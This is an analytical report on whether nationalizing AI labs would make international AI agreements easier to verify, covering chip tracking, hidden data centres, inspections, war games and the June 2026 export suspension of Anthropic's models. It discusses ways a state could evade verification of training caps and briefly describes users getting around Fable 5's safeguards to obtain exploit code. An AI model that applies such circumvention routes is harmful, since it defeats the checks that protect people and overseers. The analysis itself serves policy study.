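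## Whether state control makes agreements easier to verify

Governments would stay in an AI agreement only if they could tell whether their rivals were keeping it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this task into four checks. Inspectors would need to confirm that developers did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres were used for nothing else, and that no large hidden data centres existed. A cheater has to beat only one of these checks and would choose the weakest. An agreement that banned some kinds of AI research would also need a way to find out what researchers were working on.

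How hard a limit on AI training is to verify depends on where the limit is set. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in a month. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips almost 80 years.

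### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret buildings, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Governments would declare their chips in a registry, and inspectors would visit data centres to look for a random sample of them. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, however large the registry was.

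Chips already in use are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

A takeover could replace several companies' chip inventories with one, and the government could order every site to use it. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be easier if chips are in fewer places, but because of where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. A law that moved private companies' chips into a few monitored buildings would have the same effect. Secrecy would make the inventory harder to check against other records. Epoch AI confirms details of data centres from building permits, company documents and satellite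 images, and a classified project might leave only the images to check.

Satellite imagery works well for detecting large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that, in its test, recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts (enough to power about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites are easier to spot mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling towers or chillers that look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

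A government can hide a new data centre better than a company can, although nationalizing an existing one would not change how it looks in satellite images. A government can keep survey aircraft out of its airspace and withhold electricity records. It also may not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more. They also describe a government splitting one training run among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small to identify reliably by satellite.

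A state could hide AI training from inspectors in a data center on the seabed, though this is unlikely. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider an underwater training run on 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be hard. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults require someone to unplug and clean a part by hand. Only a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays could complete such a run. The construction would also be conspicuous, because few shipyards can build the hulls and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

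The estimate depends on failure figures that Meta chose to publish. A classified project would probably keep such figures secret, making it harder for outsiders to judge what a hidden site could achieve.

The US government could build secret data centres today without taking over any labs, but it would have more trouble finding people who could train a frontier model in them. A takeover would give it the staff and the latest models, which could make a secret site more useful but no easier to hide.

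### Inspectors and monitoring devices

State control would help most with on-site inspection. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires officials to get a warrant if a company refuses to let inspectors in. A government that owned the labs could open them all on the same day. It could also let inspectors work there permanently, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. State control would also make it easier to assign blame. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors who catch a private company breaking the rules still have to work out whether its government was behind it.

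But a government that controls every site can also keep inspectors out. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the Convention lets inspectors visit any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, although nobody has yet used this provision. American law nevertheless allows the president to refuse such a visit on national security grounds. A president could plausibly do the same for a secret AI laboratory.

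A state takeover might also deprive international inspectors of a useful partner, the national regulator. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators audit the data centres of the five to ten largest AI companies, while an international agency monitors the regulators. A regulator has its own reasons to catch a company that hides a training run, but if the state ran the lab, the regulator would be investigating its own government.

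Monitoring devices could reduce the need for inspectors to see secrets. Inspectors could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. Devices attached to a data centre could measure its power use or record data passing between chips, and inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training job to see if the results matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence of what it did, without requiring a processor that both sides trust.

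Most of this technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips with strong enough security are at least two years away. Add-on devices might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. A government that controlled the labs could order the devices installed on all its chips and accept some loss of speed, which private companies would probably resist. It would also be the adversary most able to defeat the devices, because it could spend billions of dollars trying and would have the chips in its own buildings.

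### What staff and outsiders reveal

Large projects are hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

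Human sources are even more important for checking a ban on research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on researchers telling them about banned work.

A state owner could encourage employees to report violations. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and a president could give a similar order to a national AI laboratory. But Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might use only a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance. Members of a classified project could also go to prison for revealing its secrets, whereas an employee of a private lab would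 mainly risk being fired and sued.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report is above 99%, but with 50 people it is 39%. If vetting and the threat of prison also reduced each person's chance of reporting to 0.2%, the chance of a report from the 50-person group would fall to about 10%. AI systems that do more of the research could further reduce the number of people who know, in private labs as well as public ones.

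Secrecy would also cut off the papers, court cases and other public sources that rivals now use to follow private developers. Investors in these companies expect audited accounts, where a few billion dollars of unexplained chips would be hard to hide. Researchers who move to a competitor take their knowledge with them. Foreign customers use the models every day and might notice a sudden jump in ability that no permitted training run could explain. Scher lists tests for such jumps as a possible check, but they cannot work if nobody outside the project has access to the model.

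Government ownership alone would not necessarily stop an AI company from publishing audited accounts or selling its products around the world, if the government allowed it. Saudi Aramco does both, though it belongs mostly to the Saudi state.

### Transparency against security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to the fear that inspections will expose secrets. But monitoring also has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, as Katzke and Futerman summarize the trade-off. If inspectors need to see more than a government can safely show them, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

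Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that affect this trade-off. One is whether outsiders can tell its military and civilian uses apart. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. The other is how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy, because inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to see unrelated secrets. Arms control therefore has its best chance when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not integrated.

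Good instruments can help inspectors tell banned weapons from permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a method that caused little disruption.

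Katzke and Futerman accept that agreements on AI in general would be hard to verify, since the same models have both military and civilian users. They think an agreement on superintelligence would be easier to verify, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would not yet have any users.

Katzke and Futerman have a reasonable case on distinguishability, at least for a cap on training. Inspectors enforcing a cap would only need to tell a large training run from the everyday work of answering users, without knowing what a model is for. Scher and Thiergart suggest making that easier by dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Each group could still answer users but could not efficiently join a large training run. A government that controlled all the labs could put its training chips at one site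 and restrict the connections everywhere else. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, the task would become harder if developers could split training among many small sites or train powerful models with much less computing power.

Katzke and Futerman's claim about integration is weaker. A separate research site with no customers would hold fewer outsiders' secrets than a commercial data centre, where inspectors might see data from banks and hospitals. That would be an advantage of a takeover. But a project would produce many useful models on the way to superintelligence, and the armed forces would want them long before it finished. Katzke and Futerman recommend keeping the training chips away from chips that run military AI, which would probably be easier for a civilian agency than for a defence ministry.

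### A cap on training runs, checked twice

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations. In the United States, five private developers each have 100,000 H100s, and each could reach the cap in 29 days using all its chips. The government then merges the five into one classified project with 500,000 chips. The example assumes that monitoring devices leave 2% of all computing time unexplained. All the figures are invented except the speed of the chips.

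| What inspectors check | Five private developers | One classified project |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips to sample for a 95% chance of noticing 1,000 missing** | 300 at each company, 1,500 in total | 1,500 |
| **Computing left unexplained in a year** | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at each company, a quarter of the cap | 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the cap |
| **Chance that somebody reports a violation** | 99% (500 people, 1% each) | 10% (50 people, 0.2% each) |

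After the merger, inspectors would negotiate access with one owner instead of five, but they would have to sample just as many chips.

Merging the five companies into one state project makes unexplained computing time a much bigger problem. No single company could fit a banned training run into the 2% of its computing time that goes unexplained, and at least four would have to conspire to do it. The merged project would control the unexplained time of all five, so it could exceed the cap within a year. To prevent this, inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained share to below 1.6%. The problem comes from centralization and would be just as serious if one private company had bought the other four.

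The chance of a report falls because of secrecy. If a merged project kept 500 people informed and left them as free to talk as they are now, the chance of exposure would still be 99%.

Hidden sites are a separate risk. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could reach the cap in about 29 days, or 38 days if splitting the work made training take 30% longer. The chips would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and a private developer would have to hide that spending from its auditors and investors. The US government could probably hide the purchase much more easily, because it publishes little more than the total of its intelligence budget, which was about $106 billion in 2024.

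Unexplained chip time at declared sites would be less of a concern if the connections between groups of chips were slow, because a cheater could not easily combine spare hours from thousands of groups into one large training run. Inspectors would still need regular access to the buildings to make sure nobody had replaced the cables.

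## What simulation games and scenarios suggest

In a simulation game of an AI race, people play the presidents and chief executives. Formal models fix each side's options in advance, but players can try moves that no modeller planned for, including taking over a lab. One long-running example is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

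### How Intelligence Rising works

In the basic design, two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google or Baidu. Each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. A team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be anything its members think of, and it also decides how to allocate its AI research effort. It can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

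Research advances through four levels. The highest leads to "radically transformative AI", the game's term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

The games have no fixed rule for nationalization. A state team can attempt it as a policy action, and the facilitator has to decide on the spot what happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite it as an action that different facilitators resolved differently. The games can therefore show when players attempt a takeover, but the consequences depend heavily on the facilitator's opinion.

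### When players turned to state control

Players tended to form blocs along national lines, with companies siding with their home governments. If real companies did the same in a crisis, a formal takeover would change less than it seems to. Chinese analysts who already see American labs as part of the state would expect this.

In the games, cooperation usually came only through top-down steps, such as a public-private partnership or nationalization. This gives some support to the view that state control makes agreements easier, but it is better evidence for government involvement than for government ownership, because a public-private partnership doesn't change who owns the company. International agreements appeared repeatedly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list challenges to their robustness as another recurring theme.

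Players who were losing the race resorted to force, much as the theory behind MAIM predicts. But nobody is killed in a tabletop game, and players know the session will end after four or five hours. A team that is losing in the last turn faces no later consequences, so it may take risks that a real government would not.

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for, and the policies governments adopted were mostly reactive. The designers built in this pattern, so that unless a state team acts early on regulation or foresight, companies race ahead and create problems that states then have to deal with. The limit of two policy actions per turn probably also makes a takeover more attractive, because regulating one harm at a time soon uses up a state team's actions, whereas taking over the company might deal with several harms at once. Real governments also have limited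 attention, but a real takeover would use up much of it on lawsuits, compensation and departing staff.

The games are less informative about centralization, which causes most of the effects in formal race models. If two states have one company each, nationalizing both companies leaves two projects, the same number as before.

American politics seems to strongly influence how the games turn out. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the facilitators, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". Safety could sometimes still be a priority if national security was defined broadly enough to include it. Nationalizing developers in the name of security would therefore not necessarily push safety aside, but a lot would depend on who was president.

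### Who played, and how the facilitators remembered it

The players were unusually well informed about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and in at least ten games, people already working in the field made up more than half of the group. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Other groups, which came from AI companies, think tanks, universities, insurers and elsewhere, mostly heard about the game by word of mouth.

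Expert players make more realistic moves, but they may know what the designers are worried about and play accordingly. Location is a bigger problem for questions about rival states. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, while eight were entirely online. The people playing the Chinese government were probably mostly Westerners guessing what it would do, so their reactions to American nationalization are weak evidence of how Chinese officials would react.

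Another limitation is the study's reliance on the facilitators' memories. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been, but forms exist for only 17 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each then listed answers to three broad questions, and the group sorted the answers into clusters. All three facilitators had helped design the game and had compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

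Even perfect records of the games would not give the probability of a real-world takeover. If, for illustration, the 17 documented games were a fair sample and a takeover happened in eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 23% to 72%. That rate would apply only to future games of Intelligence Rising.

A few games can still be worth taking seriously if the players are people who might make the real decisions. In September 1964, several senior American officials played SIGMA II, a Pentagon war game in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. The real bombing campaign began the following March and failed in much the same way. But few Intelligence Rising players were likely ever to make the decisions they acted out.

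### RAND's exercises: a company asks for help

RAND has run a separate series of exercises called Day After AGI. According to RAND's Girven, the team ran 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to an average of 13 or 14 people per session. RAND says participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president, and recommend a response to a crisis.

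One scenario comes close to directly testing whether Chinese state control would prompt an American takeover. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

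The main findings from the six runs of the game mention no government takeover, although a government could easily demand control of a company in return for its help. Players often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies and more government capacity to judge whether claims about AGI were true.

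The players' disagreements matter more for international relations. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. They all had the same information about the Chinese programme, so the split came from their beliefs about AGI. A real Chinese project might divide American officials the same way.

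The RAND exercise may be too short, at two hours and two turns, for a takeover to come up, so it may not show that American officials would support their labs rather than seize them. In Intelligence Rising, state teams have several turns in which to see softer measures fail. The RAND exercise also has nobody playing a Chinese government that responds to the players' advice. They advise an American president about a Chinese programme whose actions are scripted.

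### China centralizes first in *AI 2027*

A scenario is a single story about how events might unfold, and its writers choose every move. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote theirs as a forecast, with accuracy as the stated goal. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The Chinese government takes control of its labs early, while the American government tightens its grip in steps and stops short of nationalization:

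| Date in the scenario | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Mid-2026** | The government begins nationalizing AI research and building a secure site for DeepCent at a nuclear power plant | OpenBrain is about six months ahead |
| **February 2027** | Spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model | The president declines to nationalize OpenBrain but tightens its security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent |
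| **August 2027** | Almost all of the country's AI compute works for DeepCent | Officials plan how to seize other labs' data centres, and how to bomb Chinese ones |
| **October 2027** | DeepCent is two months behind | The government joins OpenBrain's managers on an Oversight Committee |

In the AI 2027 scenario, China centralizes its AI development because it is losing. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, spread across several companies, and merging them is the quickest way to get more out of that compute. Over the following year, its best researchers move into a single group and share their data and methods. The American president has less need to centralize, and his advisers warn him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

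Under the American contingency plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. A rival would then face one enormous American project, even though a private company still owned it.

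In the scenario, centralization also makes China's AI chips harder to hack but a better target for bombing. The American cyberattacks do little immediate damage, because by then 40% of China's AI compute is at a site with no outside connections. Six months later, the Pentagon is planning physical strikes.

China's gap with OpenBrain falls from six months to two, but the difference in capability can still grow because AI systems are speeding up research. In early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI help. If that pace held until the middle of the year, a six-month gap would equal about nine months of unaided progress. The multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 by August, so a two-month gap equals 20 to 50 months of unaided progress.

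In the scenario, the Chinese government has full control of its AI labs but still can't get a treaty. It has good reason to want one, since it expects to lose the AI race, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because the White House prefers to extend its lead. This account of American priorities is a guess, though the Shenzhen talks of November 2026 do little to contradict it.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the exercises cannot independently confirm its forecast. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one held after the scenario came out. About a dozen people played, with a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. Adler played the AI system, and dice determined its values. In the game, AI improved at the speed the scenario had predicted, so the players' behavior gives people who doubt that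 speed little reason to change their minds.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his colleagues did not predict full nationalization of the companies. They expected governments to treat them more like uranium miners, as private businesses that the state watches closely for security reasons.

### What has happened since

By mid-2026, the forecasts in *AI 2027* were proving more accurate on technology than on politics. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. They still thought that 12% was reasonable for China's share of compute, and that a gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was basically right. But they called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because they had seen no sign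 that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects.

Slower AI progress could explain only part of the delay. The scenario, published in April 2025, has Chinese nationalization starting about 14 months later. At 75% of the predicted speed, it would have started around November 2026, but no state had nationalized a frontier developer by December. One late event is weak evidence, and the first steps might be hard to see from outside. Still, the Chinese government may feel less need to merge its labs than the scenario assumes, perhaps because it already has so much influence over them.

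The US government intervened sooner than in the scenario. There, the White House puts OpenBrain on a "shorter leash" in February 2027, after the company's model weights are stolen. In reality, the government had forced an Anthropic model off the market by June 2026, without any such theft.

The group's expectations about timing have moved in both directions. According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, the writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update moved the group's estimates slightly earlier again. If these estimates are right, governments may have only a couple of years to decide how much control they want.

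The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries reach a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, according to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. Governments could in principle impose such a regime without owning the labs.

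## Allied access to models: the June 2026 suspension and what a takeover would change

US allies protested the loudest when the US government first cut off foreigners' access to frontier models in June 2026. Simulation games about AI, however, mostly give the main roles to the United States and China.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and shared it with Project Glasswing, a vetted group of organizations that used it to fix their own systems. British bodies got early access but the rest of Europe did not, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

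On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Key (2026) reports in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

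On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. The EU lost an offer of access rather than a working tool. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported in early June that the EU still had to set up safeguards and that ENISA had no active access.

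ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The formal controls account for less than three weeks of the three-month delay. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over its foreign Glasswing partners in July, and the terms of ENISA's access took months to settle. By contrast, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

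### Why foreigners inside the United States counted

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public rule-making. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could formally have applied for licences, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly do so for each foreign user.

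The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, US law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule exempts permanent residents, so a Canadian with a green card could have kept her access if Anthropic had been able to tell her apart from a colleague on a work visa.

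It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares model access to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Similarly, a user can train another model on Fable's answers to thousands of questions, but the possibility of this laborious process does not obviously make each answer a release of the technology.

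*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's position more plausible, at least in part. A model's weights fit the export rules well, and some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology because they help people build or use cyberweapons. But on that theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such outputs. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

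### Two accounts of the danger

The government said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

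Anthropic called the technique narrow. It essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. The company later confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, and that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit.

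Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem, but its account is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

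The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that reproduced Amazon's results. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order denied allies an ability that China already had. But this applies only to the flaws Amazon reported. Mythos 5 without safeguards was much more capable, and the government had better reason to worry about who used it.

### How allies reacted

The European Commission responded mildly at first. Its spokesman said on 14 June that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The next day the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and "not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Later in the month a senior Commission official, Roberto Viola, warned that the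 restrictions could push Europe from cooperation with the United States towards a more defensive policy (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Evidently a close ally could help check an American model for dangers and still lose the right to use it.

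Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming Washington. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he told reporters, adding that the mistake would be to learn nothing and fail to diversify (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)).

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, noted that the suspension might hurt Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance that includes Japan and South Korea and had recently gained India. The alliance is meant to tie its members to American AI, which is harder to do if the US can withdraw the models overnight. Asian customers also had alternatives. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions helped AI developers in the region, and that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did.

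Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so Key is probably right that the disruption was minimal. Some politicians exaggerated the immediate damage. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said the order had suddenly stripped hospitals, companies and researchers of the model. A ban on a model that hospitals had used for a year would strain relations with allies much more.

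SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued mainly that the ban made it harder to find and patch flaws. Many of these flaws are in software that both American and foreign organizations use, so a bank in Frankfurt that cannot repair its systems may leave its American partners exposed too.

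The G7 summit in France opened three days after the shutdown. Leaders there discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One source said the partners could be countries or companies (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). If the partner is Germany, the German government can decide which of its hospitals and agencies need the model most, but if it is a company such as Siemens, the US government keeps that decision. Nine days after the summit, the US government named its first trusted partners, all of them American.

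### The terms of the return

To get the controls on its models lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Allies therefore regained access on terms they had no part in setting, and Washington could revoke that access.

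Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful to users everywhere than it had been before the suspension.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order. It first released the model only to a small group of vetted partners, and it shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "quite" the one the company thought best. An ally may find this kind of restriction harder to fight than an export control, because there is no letter to publish and nothing for a customer to challenge in court. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary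 process.

### Who would decide after a takeover

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two frontier models, although it owned no part of the company that made them. A takeover would still make a difference to the allies, because much of what helped them came from the resistance of a company that wanted its foreign customers back.

Today a private lab can sell to a customer in Osaka unless the government finds a legal basis to forbid it. After a takeover, the customer would have no access until an official approved it. An official who approves a foreign release takes the blame if somebody misuses the model, and gets little credit if it helps a Japanese hospital. So officials would probably be cautious most of the time, even if nobody in the government wished Japan any harm.

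After a takeover, allies would also find it harder to learn who had cut off their access and why. In June, Anthropic published its objections within hours, Bloomberg published the export control letter four days later, and four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department who decided whether to restore access (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A government lab could refuse an ally without such a letter, and its managers would be unlikely to criticize their superiors in public.

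Anthropic also had a strong financial reason to settle quickly, and it did. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. A government-funded lab would face much less of this financial pressure.

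Rozenshtein thinks the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government would still have that motive if it took over one lab and left the others private. The motive would be weaker if it merged all the labs into a project that sold nothing.

In June, allies also benefited by accident from Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality. Americans lost the models too, so American companies had their own reasons to complain. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their systems pass requests to a controlled model. Once those checks exist, the government could exclude foreigners in a future ban without interrupting Americans' access. Private labs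 may build the checks anyway, but if a state lab required them from the start, a ban on foreigners alone would cause almost no disruption at home.

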